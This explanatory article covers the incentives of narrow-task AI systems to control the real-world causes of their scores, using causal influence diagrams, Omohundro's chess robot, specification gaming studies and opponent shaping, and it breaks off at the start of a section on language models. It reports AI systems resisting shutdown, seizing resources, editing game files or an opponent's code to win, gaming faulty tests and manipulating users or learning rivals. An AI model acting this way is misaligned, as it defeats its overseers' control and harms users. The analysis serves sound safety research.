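# Incentives of narrow-task AI systems to control the real-world causes of their results

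## Narrow tasks and the causes behind their outcomes

Developers score a narrow-task AI system on the outcome of its one job, such as whether it won a game, how close its forecast came, or how well it translated a sentence. Some causes of each outcome lie outside the task as the developers described it. A system that can affect those causes may score higher by doing so than by getting better at its job.

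Suppose a program plays a board game and earns one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Its chance of winning depends on its moves, the strength of its opponent, the computing power it has for looking ahead, and the games it learned from, which determine how well it judges a position. If the scoring software reads the winner from a file, the point goes to whichever player the file names. The scoring rule mentions only winning, but a change to any of these things could raise the program's score. Most game-playing programs can only output legal moves, so they can't change the other factors, but a program with access to the computer that hosts the game might be able to.

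An agent is a system that picks actions to do well on some objective; the word doesn't imply consciousness or wishes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to reset, here a single game, over which rewards are summed. A task-scoped objective is a goal or score defined only over the outcome of one task. An upstream variable is anything in the world that affects that outcome, and a reachable variable is one that the system's decisions can change.

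A system can't influence many of the upstream variables that affect its results. In their series of posts *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn because he wants green grass. He would benefit from controlling the weather, which also affects the grass, but nothing he does with the sprinkler changes it. Similarly, an opponent's fixed skill affects a game-playing program's results, but a program that can only output moves can't change that skill. Nor can it change the games it has already learned from, though it may be able to influence the games it will learn from later.

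### The chess robot and the bounded service

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, published in conference proceedings in early 2008) argued that a harmless goal does not make a machine harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His recurring example was a chess-playing robot. He doubted that a built-in time limit would help much without very careful design, because the robot could create helpers that had no time limit.

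A chess robot that is off wins no games, so anything that keeps it running raises its expected number of wins. In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that such a robot "will resist being turned off" and would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why it would seek resources. A robot whose objective is to win as many games as possible against good players "would benefit from additional money for buying chess books and hiring chess tutors", and nothing in that objective counts against robbing a bank to get the money.

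This requires the robot to have ways to act on off switches, bank accounts and other people's computers. The robot must also know that it is a machine with an off switch, and be able to foresee the consequences of its actions. Finally, its objective must cover an open-ended future in which there are always more games to play.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, considered a different kind of advanced AI, a collection of services that each perform a task. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, he had said that such systems do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". In his view, essentially all practical tasks are or can be "directly and naturally bounded in scope ...". Within such a task, longer-term aims like self-preservation and gathering resources "would offer no net benefit". Because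 these aims would waste effort, developers who optimise a system for its task can train them out, along with off-task planning. His example was Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, however much intelligence it applies.

Drexler's argument allows the system to have broad knowledge. A translation system improves with knowledge of sport, history and chemistry, but it still only turns one string of text into another. He did assume that developers set bounds on time, resources and action, and that the bounds hold. He left open how many tasks are like translation.

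The two differ largely because of their time spans. Suppose a program wins 60% of its games and could forfeit one game to obtain extra processors that raise its chance to 65% in every later game. A service whose task ends with the current game should refuse the trade, because it would lose 0.6 expected wins and gain nothing. Over *N* games, the program can expect 0.65 × (*N* − 1) wins with the trade and 0.6 × *N* without it. These are equal at thirteen games, and the trade yields more wins beyond that, so a robot that counts every game it will ever play should take it.

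But this assumes that the system must sacrifice a game to get the processors. If getting them takes only a few seconds in the middle of a game, the extra computing power can make up for the lost time before the game ends. Drexler reports that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in a conversation around 1990 that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could be served by "converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery". That goal is narrow and concerns a single game, but it sets no level of play at which more machinery stops helping. Drexler also warns about a system trained by reinforcement learning (training on rewards) that has internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. Such a system could bet against a company's shares and then profit by crashing a power grid.

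Drexler and Omohundro disagree less than they seem to. Drexler accepts that goals of indefinite scope and duration can produce the behaviour that Omohundro described, and the chess robot would have no use for a bank if its objective ended at checkmate and it could only move pieces. They differ mostly over which of these conditions people will build into AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written after large language models arrived, Drexler judged that his model of AI development "fits today's reality quite well", though the technology itself had surprised him. Neither argument settles the case in which the task is short and the score narrow, but the system can easily change an upstream variable before the task ends. Language models that work through a command line are often in this situation.

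### Incentive, training and action

People arguing about the chess robot tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the task contains an incentive, meaning that changing some reachable variable would raise the expected score. The second is whether training produces a policy that responds to that incentive. The third is whether the trained system acts on it in a given situation.

The incentive comes from the task and how it is scored, so it exists before any system is trained. A program that played random moves would have the same incentive to weaken its opponent as a very strong program, but it would not act on that incentive systematically.

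The theory has to make assumptions about training. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) states that its method models an agent that "knows" its setting because its developers either designed it for that setting or trained it there beforehand. The paper also assumes that after training ends and rewards stop arriving, the agent still acts as if it were collecting its training reward. That may be a good approximation for some systems and a poor one for others. Drexler objected to the whole picture of reward-seeking systems, arguing that rewards give the learning process information and direction, but that it does not follow that the finished system values them.

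*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a language model can score highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend, which is called specification gaming. It compares four pairs of models. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first one further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed the score more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with the training's emphasis on mathematics and code.

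Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, since some earlier models could not get far enough into the harder settings to find the exploit. Much of this behaviour also involves no control over an upstream variable. For example, a model that writes wrong code to satisfy a faulty test does not change the test. The customer-service setting comes closer to such control, because the model decides whether a customer gets the link for rating its work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how much more often it withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones.

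Instructions can affect a model's actions more than anything in the task does. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, described a game of tic-tac-toe to three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and r1. It was the model's turn, but its opponent threatened to complete both diagonals and would play perfectly, so no legal move could prevent a loss. The description also listed files that the model could edit, including the current board, the rules of the game and the opponent's program.

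Changing one sentence of the prompt changed what the models chose to do, although the board, the files and the opponent stayed the same. When the prompt said only that the aim was to win, o1 and r1 always chose a legal move, and o3-mini chose to edit a file in 6% of trials. When it told the models that they always find a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless, they chose an edit in 77% of trials. These edits were usually to the board, though o3-mini chose to edit the opponent's program in 12% of its trials. A third prompt, about never considering a losing move, led all three models to quit the game more than half the time.

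Malmqvist ran none of the commands the model chose, and a prompt that lists an editing command introduces the idea of editing to the model. The result still shows why a low rate of misbehaviour under one prompt is weak evidence about whether the incentive exists.

### Drawing the board game

A causal influence diagram describes the incentive, but not training or action. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a graph of causes and effects in which some nodes represent the agent's decisions, others represent the quantities it tries to maximise, and the rest represent ordinary facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means that the first causally affects the second. Arrows into a decision, which are drawn dotted by convention, show what the agent can observe when it chooses.

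For the board game, let the decision be what the program does on one turn and let the score be the point it may receive at the end. Between the two lie several other nodes:

- the position on the board after the turn
- the opponent's skill
- the computing power available for the program's later moves
- the strength of the program's later play
- the result, and the record of the result

In the diagram, arrows run from the position, the opponent's skill and the strength of later play to the result, from the result to the record, and from the record to the score. Computing power and the games the program learned from both affect the strength of later play, but no arrow runs from the decision to those games.

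The last step is to draw the arrows that leave the program's decision. If the program can only make legal moves, and the opponent does not learn from them, the only arrow goes to the position on the board. The opponent's skill and the computing power still affect the result, but the program cannot affect them. If the scoring rule stays the same but the program can also issue commands on the computer that hosts the game, the decision gains arrows to the opponent's skill, the computing power and the record. The program could change the opponent's skill, for example, by editing the opponent's code.

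In either version, the position on the board affects the result and the system can influence it. Nobody objects to this, because playing well means steering the position. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pong, where an agent has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot intercept it. The diagram does not distinguish this influence from rewriting the opponent's code, so developers have to specify which ways of influencing the score they meant to allow.

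A diagram of the task also has to show exactly what the score measures. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro imagined that the chess robot keeps an internal register of games won. If its objective is to make the number in the register as large as possible, a small sub-program that increases the number does better than any amount of chess. Tampering with the register gains nothing if the objective is to actually win games. The arrow into the score starts at the register in the first case and at the result of the games in the second.

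The arrows in a diagram must represent causes, not just correlations. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which formally defines these incentives, shows pairs of diagrams that agree on every probability under any policy, though only the fully causal diagram represents the incentives correctly. A correct diagram can show that extra processors would strengthen the program's later play and that the program could get them, but not how much it would gain. That depends on probabilities the diagram doesn't contain, and the gain is zero against an opponent that already loses every game.

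## How a causal diagram shows a control incentive

In the board-game diagram, a program with command-line access can affect its own computing power, which affects the result. The arrows don't show whether the program gains anything by doing so. To find out, an analyst needs a structural causal influence model, a causal influence diagram with numbers attached. *Agent Incentives* defines these models and uses them to define control incentives, building on a 2002 proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid.

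### Adding numbers to the diagram

Besides the decision nodes, the diagram has utility nodes, which represent the agent's score, and chance nodes, which represent everything else. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

Each node in the model has a random input, which stands for everything that affects the node but does not appear in the diagram. These inputs are independent of one another, and the model specifies their probabilities. Each chance node and utility node also has a structural function, which computes the node's value from its random input and the values of the nodes whose arrows point to it.

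A decision node has no structural function until the agent supplies one, called a policy. The policy may use the node's random input to randomise its choice. Once the policy is set, the random inputs determine everything else, so the analyst can calculate the expected score. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score.

Suppose the board-game program has two options on its turn. It can play at once, or it can first spend time acquiring more processors. Its computing power for later moves is high if it acquires them and low if it does not. The chance of winning depends both on how the program spends its time and on the computing power it ends up with. With invented numbers:

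| | Low computing power | High computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Plays at once | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Spends time acquiring | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The structural function for the result has a random input, a whole number from 1 to 100, with each number equally likely. The program wins if that number is no higher than the percentage in the matching cell.

The decision fixes the row and the column together, so only two of the four cells can occur. Playing at once leaves computing power low and wins with probability 0.60. Acquiring makes it high and wins with probability 0.80, so acquiring is optimal. The definitions below still depend on the other two cells.

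### Value of control and control incentive

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could expect a higher score by choosing that variable's structural function as well as its own policy. Definition 15 of *Agent Incentives* puts this as an inequality:

best expected score from choosing a policy < best expected score from choosing a policy and a new function for *X*

In the board game, the new function could make computing power high whatever the program does. The program should then play at once, and it wins with probability 0.90. Without the new function, its best chance of winning is 0.80, so the value of controlling computing power is 0.10.

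This definition doesn't require the agent to be able to change *X*. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a chess-playing AI, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation even if it couldn't cause it. An earlier paper by Everitt and colleagues had treated positive value of control as an incentive in itself. Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour, and proposed a definition limited to effects that the agent's decision can have.

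That definition uses a nested counterfactual, which places one "what if" inside another. The inner one gives the value *X* would have had if the agent had made some alternative decision *d*. The outer one gives the score that would have resulted if *X* had that value while everything else still followed from the agent's actual decision.

Here the program's actual decision is to acquire processors, and *d* is to play at once. Computing power would have been low under *d*, so the analyst sets it to low but leaves the time spent unchanged. This lowers the chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.50, the value in the bottom-left cell. The random input is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the draws between 51 and 80. In those 30 games out of 100, the program wins with the extra processors and would have lost without them.

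Comparing 0.80 with 0.60 shows whether acquiring computing power is better than playing at once. The difference of 0.20 combines a gain of 0.30 from the computing power with a loss of 0.10 from the time spent acquiring it. The nested counterfactual instead isolates the part of the decision's effect that passes through *X*.

Definition 17 of *Agent Incentives* states the condition formally. Given what the agent observes, there is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy:

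expected score with *X* as decision *d* would have made it ≠ expected score

The definition does not specify where *d* comes from. Carey and colleagues give a more explicit version, which requires that for every optimal policy there is some observation that can occur and some alternative decision for which the two expected scores differ.

### An incentive that the best policy leaves alone

The condition uses "not equal" rather than "less than", which has an odd consequence. Suppose that acquiring processors takes longer, so that the chances of winning in the bottom row fall to 0.28 with low computing power and 0.58 with high. Acquiring processors then wins with probability 0.58, while playing at once still wins with probability 0.60, so the optimal program plays at once and does not increase its computing power.

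The formal incentive is still there. The actual decision is now to play at once, and the alternative *d* is to acquire, which would have made computing power high. Setting computing power to high while the program still plays at once gives the top-right cell, 0.90. This differs from 0.60, so the definition is satisfied. The program would gain from having more computing power, but it can't get it without spending time acquiring it.

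So even a perfect agent may not change a variable it has a control incentive on. Its decision depends on how much time and other resources the available routes take, and a small difference can reverse it. If a slightly faster route raised the acquiring program's chance from 0.58 to 0.61, acquiring would become optimal again. Developers who saw the program play immediately in every test would learn that acquiring processors took too much at the time, but not whether extra processors would help it.

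If the program can only output moves, the diagram has no arrow from its decision to computing power. Computing power would then be low under any alternative decision *d*, so the nested counterfactual gives 0.60, the same as the actual score, and there is no control incentive. The value of control is nevertheless 0.30, because a program given the processors would win with probability 0.90. This is three times the value of control when the program could acquire processors quickly, so a high value of control is poor evidence that a system will interfere with something.

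### Reading the incentive from the arrows

Developers rarely have a table of probabilities like this one. With Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives*, they can use the diagram alone to tell whether a system could have a control incentive. A diagram admits a control incentive on *X* if at least one choice of functions and probabilities that fits its arrows produces the incentive. By the theorem, a diagram with a single decision admits a control incentive on *X* exactly when it has a directed path (one that follows the direction of the arrows) from the decision through *X* to a utility node.

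There is no incentive to control *X* unless a directed path leads from the decision through *X* to the score. If no directed path leads from the decision to *X*, *X* has the same value under every decision, so replacing it with the value it would have had under *d* changes nothing. If no directed path leads from *X* to the score, the replacement may change *X* but not the score. In both cases the actual and counterfactual scores are equal for every draw of the random inputs, and therefore equal on average.

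The proof of the other direction constructs an example in which the decision is 0 or 1, each later node on the path copies the node before it, and every other node is 0. The score then equals the decision, so the optimal decision is 1, which scores 1. If *X* instead had the value that decision 0 would have given it, the rest of the path would copy that 0 and the score would be 0. Because the score changes, this model has a control incentive on *X*.

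This proves only that some numbers would produce the incentive, and the real numbers may not. If every cell in the board-game table held the same probability, the diagram would still have the path through computing power, but there would be no incentive.

A path can also appear only because the diagram is too coarse. Suppose the program can add memory to its computer but not processors, and only processors improve its play. A diagram with a single node for "computing power" will show a path from the decision to the result, although no effect passes along it. Separate nodes for memory and processors would remove the path. The test can therefore rule out a control incentive if the diagram is right, but a positive result is only a reason to look more closely.

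The test for value of control is similar. A diagram admits value of control for *X* when a directed path leads from *X* to the score after the analyst deletes arrows from observations that could not improve the decision. The path need not start at the decision, so the opponent's resignation can pass this test but fail the other.

### Three ways to break the path

Theorem 18 also shows how developers can remove an unwanted incentive. A path through *X* runs from the decision to *X* and then from *X* to the score, and breaking either part removes the incentive. Developers can break the second part by changing how the task works or what they score.

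One option is to make *X* unreachable. In the board game, the developers would remove the program's access to the machine that hosts it, which leaves the comparison at 0.60 against 0.60. They must block every route, because a path remains if the program can't run commands but can message an administrator who allocates processors. They also lose any useful work the program did through the access they removed.

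Another is to make the outcome insensitive to *X*. Suppose the program examines the same number of positions before each move, however fast its computer is, and the game has no clock. Extra processors would then make it finish sooner but not play better, and playing at once would win with probability 0.60 in both columns. But the program then can't benefit from better hardware, even when its owners supply it. Here too, the design can fail if *X* affects the outcome by a second route. For example, if the opponent runs on the same computer and still depends on its speed, taking processors would weaken the opponent.

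The remaining option is to stop counting the part of the score that *X* affects. The developers could score each turn by a separate program's estimate of the resulting position, assuming both sides have ordinary computing power from then on. Acquiring processors for later moves would still improve those moves, but the improvement would no longer count toward this turn's score.

*Agent Incentives* applies this idea to a system that recommends posts and earns a score for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, and a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. Because the diagram has a path from posts through opinions to clicks, the system can have an incentive to manipulate the user. The proposed redesign scores the system on clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of on actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then no longer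 raises the score, but choosing posts that the user would like still does.

The redesign depends on how well the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the system influenced them. If its training data come from users whose opinions earlier posts had already shifted, its predictions may reflect that manipulation. The paper suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

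Leaving an effect out of the system's score doesn't prevent that effect. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) calls such scores path-specific objectives and notes that they work only if *X* can withstand the system's unintentional influence. He defines a separate concept, the impact incentive, which also covers side effects.

### What the test takes for granted

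Whoever draws the diagram must know what affects what. A finding of no incentive depends on certain arrows being absent, so forgetting one arrow can make the finding false. For example, if the computer that hosts the game reads its job priorities from a folder that the program can write to, the program can affect how much computing power it gets, even though nobody intended this. *Agent Incentives* argues that this difficulty is partly alleviated because causal relationships often follow from how developers design the agent and its objective. That argument is reasonable for a program that outputs legal moves, but much weaker for an agent with a general-purpose computer and an internet connection, because its developers did not design most of what it can affect.

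Carey notes that in some situations, what affects what depends on earlier events, so no fixed diagram describes them well. He adds that the test is less useful when data are plentiful, because an analyst who can run enough experiments may be able to measure the relevant effects directly.

The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It counts a difference between 0.80 and 0.79 as an incentive, just as it does a difference between 0.80 and 0.50. Measuring the strength requires the cells for situations that never occur in normal play. In the board game, an experimenter could estimate the 0.90 by installing the processors beforehand and counting wins. In general this can be harder, because the comparison involves two versions of events that cannot both happen. Carey concludes that estimating the strength from realistic data requires either extra assumptions about independence or different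 definitions. He adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is actually present when the diagram allows one.

If a variable lies on no path, a system can't raise its score through that variable under any policy, so the finding of no incentive doesn't depend on the policy being optimal. A badly trained program might still try to control the variable out of a habit it learned elsewhere, or change it by accident. When a path does exist, the definition compares scores only under optimal policies, and a weak system may never find the path.

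The result can also depend on which part of a system the analyst treats as the agent. Carey illustrates this with Q-learning, in which a program learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose an action changes the program's surroundings and the reward depends on that change. If the analyst treats the whole program as an agent scored on reward, the surroundings lie on the path from action to reward, and the diagram allows a control incentive on them.

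The analyst could instead treat only the part of the program that picks the action as the agent, and the estimate as its score. The estimate depends on the present situation and the action, so the later state of the surroundings becomes a side effect, and the incentive to control it disappears from the diagram. The program is physically the same in both diagrams, and any harmful influence may be just as finely tuned to the reward. The second diagram leaves out the training that fitted the estimates to past rewards.

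Finally, the theorem treats everything outside the agent as environment. Carey warns that if a rival can observe the agent's policy and respond strategically, the two policies may influence each other through paths that the single-agent diagram does not show.

### Reducing a long task to one decision

Theorem 18 covers a single decision, but a game has many moves and an office task may take hundreds of commands. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy, the rule the system follows throughout the task, as the decision. *Agent Incentives* does this for reinforcement learning, where an agent acts step by step and training selects its policy. The decision node then needs an arrow to everything that any step could affect, so a variable counts as reachable if the system can change it at any point in the task.

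Another solution is to examine one step at a time and turn the other steps into chance nodes by assuming a policy for them. The board-game diagram already does this by representing the program's later moves as the strength of its later play. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method to stop agents from learning multi-step exploits, applies the theorem to one action at a time in a multi-step task.

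An agent's control incentive at one step can depend on what it does at other steps. Carey gives the example of a lock with two digits, both of which must be 9. If the agent has set the first digit to 9, it has a control incentive on the second, because setting it to 9 opens the lock. If it has set the first digit to 8, it has no such incentive, because no choice of second digit can open the lock. Similarly, a board-game program gains nothing from acquiring processors if it doesn't use them for its later moves.

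When a task involves several decisions, "the incentive at this step" is ambiguous. It could mean an incentive under every policy for the other steps or under at least one, counting either all possible policies or only optimal ones. Carey defines all four versions. The weakest requires only that some policy, however bad, would create the incentive. He proves that if the diagram has no path through *X* once the other decisions become chance nodes, none of the four is present. The diagram can therefore rule out the incentive in long tasks too, if the analyst repeats the check at every decision. Finding a path is even weaker evidence of an incentive than it is for a single decision, since the incentive may depend on later behaviour that no sensible policy would include.

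### Which variables an agent aims to change

When acquiring processors was slow, the program had a control incentive on its computing power but did not act on it. Accounts of intention instead try to identify the variables that explain an agent's choice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed one in 2015, in research on how people judge the intentions behind moral decisions. *Agent Incentives* describes their method as hypothetically deleting nodes from an influence diagram to find the ones the agent intends to control. The paper considers this concept more refined than a control incentive, because it includes only the nodes that determine what the optimal policy does, but finds the definition insufficiently formal.

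*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines intention. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would not want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still want to start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction is an unintended side effect.

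In the board game with quick acquisition, the program acquires processors and wins with probability 0.80. If it were guaranteed high computing power without acquiring anything, it could play immediately and win with probability 0.90. Playing immediately would then be at least as good as acquiring processors, so the program intends to have high computing power.

When acquisition is slow, the program plays at once and its computing power stays low. Guaranteeing low computing power would not make acquiring more attractive, because acquiring would then win with probability only 0.28, compared with 0.60 for playing at once. Low computing power is therefore not the reason the program plays at once. Under the definition, the program has no intention regarding computing power, although the control incentive is present.

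The full definition allows for agents whose reasons are sufficient only in combination. For example, a donor may want to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax bill, but would keep the money if she got only one of these. The definition therefore uses a smallest set of outcomes that together explain the choice. It also specifies the random circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, so that lucky results don't count as intended.

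An earlier definition of intention, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, can count lucky outcomes as intended. Ward and colleagues give the example of a video recommender that scores when the user keeps watching, and a user who sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the recommender can intend for the user to fall asleep, because that is its best possible result, even though it can't influence whether that happens. Value of control is a poor guide to incentives for the same reason.

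Carey adds a version of intention, which he tests by checking whether the chosen policy would do as badly as the alternative if it lost only its effect on *X*. With quick acquisition, the program that acquires processors but ends up with low computing power wins with probability 0.50, which is worse than the 0.60 it would get by playing at once, so this test also finds an intention. The two versions would disagree if the time spent acquiring also helped the program to think, so that it won with probability 0.70 even when computing power stayed low. Acquiring would then beat playing at once even without extra processors, so Carey's version would not find an intention. The control incentive would remain, because 0.80 differs from 0.70, and so would intention as Ward and colleagues define it.

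None of these refinements changes the test on the diagram. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend to influence *X* only if a directed path runs from its decision through *X* to its score, and that for any such path, some choice of numbers produces the intention. Carey proves the same for his version. The arrows alone therefore don't show whether the agent aims to change a variable or would merely benefit from changing it. That depends on the numbers and on the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

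Because the beliefs of a trained system are difficult to examine, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees the outcome and observes whether the system changes what it does. In the board-game example, the experimenter would supply the processors for free and watch whether the program still spends time trying to acquire them.

The test has also been applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin that normally lies at the far right of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of an agent that had trained only on normal levels, the agent carried on to the end of the level, which suggests that it was not going there to get the coin. Agents that had found coins in many different places during training went for the coin instead. In the normal levels, reaching the far right and getting the coin both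 lie on the path to the reward. A diagram of that training task would therefore admit a control incentive on both, but it could not show which one the trained agent would pursue.

The test is less reliable for language models, where the experimenter guarantees an outcome by rewording the prompt. The new wording can also change the model's view of the situation or its priorities, and the test can't separate these effects. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to make the user say "banana". As the definition predicts, it stopped hinting when the user had already said the word but kept hinting when the user said "apple" instead. They also asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order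 to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user and the test gives the wrong answer. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm, in which case the literal result may be correct.

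## Opponents: steering a rival that learns

A board-game program that can only output legal moves can still affect how its opponent will play later if the opponent learns from their games. Every move then becomes part of the opponent's training data, so the program doesn't need access to the opponent's code or computer.

Suppose the program and its opponent play a series of episodes, and after each one the opponent adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it plays. A causal path then runs from the program's play in one episode to the opponent's updated parameters, to the opponent's play in the next episode, and to the program's payoff in that next episode.

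When the score covers a single episode, the program has no control incentive on the opponent's parameters. It can no longer change the present parameters, which affect the score, and it can change only the parameters that the opponent will use next time, which don't. Neither set lies on a directed path from decision to score. Adding up payoffs over several episodes completes the path, as it does for any influence that outlasts an episode.

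A system can steer an opponent sooner if the opponent has memory within an episode. A player that copies its rival's last move, or a language model that reads the conversation so far, can change its behaviour before the episode ends even if its parameters stay the same. Scoring one episode at a time does not prevent this kind of steering.

### Two learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers usually study this in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly and simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used the following payoffs, with the row player's first:

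| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns a player more in any given round, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets −2, whereas each would get −1 if both cooperated. Repetition makes cooperation possible because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

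A player's best move can depend on how many episodes count toward its score. Suppose each episode is a single round, and the opponent defects now but will cooperate next time if the player cooperates now. A player scored only on this episode should defect, because defecting earns −2 and cooperating earns −3. A player scored on both episodes should cooperate now and defect next time, for a total of −3 + 0 = −3, because defecting twice would earn −4.

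The nested counterfactual keeps the player's moves but gives the opponent the parameters it would have had if the player had defected at first. The opponent then defects in both episodes, and the player's total falls to −5. Since −5 differs from −3, there is a control incentive on the opponent's parameters. A learner can also face this kind of trade without an opponent, if its earlier choices set its later payoffs.

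In the experiments, each episode contains many rounds. A simple strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. A naive learner adjusts these probabilities in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the opponent's strategy stayed the same. When Foerster and colleagues paired two naive learners, both learned to defect and averaged a payoff of −1.98 per round.

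### Looking ahead to the next update

Opponent shaping means choosing one's own play so as to steer how the opponent learns. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, does this by looking one update ahead. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' parameters, and V₁ and V₂ for their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA player takes three steps:

1. It predicts the change Δθ₂ that a naive opponent would make next, which is a small step in the direction that increases V₂.
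2. It calculates V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its own payoff after the opponent has made that change.
3. It adjusts θ₁ to increase this payoff, allowing for the fact that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁.

For small steps, this adds one term to the naive update, the product of two factors. One measures how θ₁ affects the opponent's next change, and the other measures how the opponent's parameters affect V₁. They match the two halves of the causal path from play, through the opponent's parameters, to the payoff. If either factor is zero, the LOLA player learns as a naive learner does. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proves a more general version, in which the opponent may update beliefs instead of parameters.

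Two LOLA players playing each other averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA player played a naive learner, the LOLA player earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than two naive learners earned playing each other.

LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them based on the opponent's moves. Estimation made it less reliable in the Coin Game, where a player gains a point for taking any coin, but the rival loses two points if the coin is the rival's colour. LOLA players took their own colour about 80% of the time when they had access to each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to estimate them. The method also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA players play each other.

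### Treating each episode as one move

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that removes the need to predict the opponent's update. M-FOS treats each episode as a single move in a larger game. For each move, it picks a strategy, the two players play the episode, and the opponent updates by whatever learning rule it uses. The payoff for the move is M-FOS's return from that episode. After 100 episodes, the researchers adjust M-FOS to increase its total return, and the process starts again with a fresh opponent.

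No formula tells M-FOS how the opponent learns. It finds out by trial and error which early play leads to high payoffs later. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS could see both players' latest strategies. The average payoffs, on the scale of the table above, were:

| Players | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
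| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

A player that always defects never averages less than −2, so the naive learner would have done better against M-FOS by never cooperating. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner cooperated often. It then alternated between defection and a strategy that still gave the naive learner a reason to cooperate. The naive learner changes its strategy only slightly at each update, so it could not find the best reply before M-FOS changed strategy again.

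Lu and colleagues also tested an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and plays the best reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 by using extortion, in which a player makes cooperation the other side's best reply while keeping a disproportionate share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that this is possible.

The result against LOLA depended on how the researchers trained M-FOS. When they used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates, M-FOS exploited LOLA, as the table shows. When they used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. The game and the objective were the same in both cases, so M-FOS had the same incentive.

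Training must also give an action credit for what it does to later episodes. This is difficult because a learning opponent usually updates on a batch of games played in parallel. One action has only a small effect on that update, but the update changes the opponent's play in every game of the batch. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) derives a training rule that accounts for both effects. Players trained with it learned to extort naive learners. The same neural network trained with the M-FOS rule, which gives the current episode too much weight, defected from the start and earned less.

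### Language models as shapers

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and each chose its move by outputting a single token such as "C" or "D". The researchers trained both with PPO, but on different schedules.

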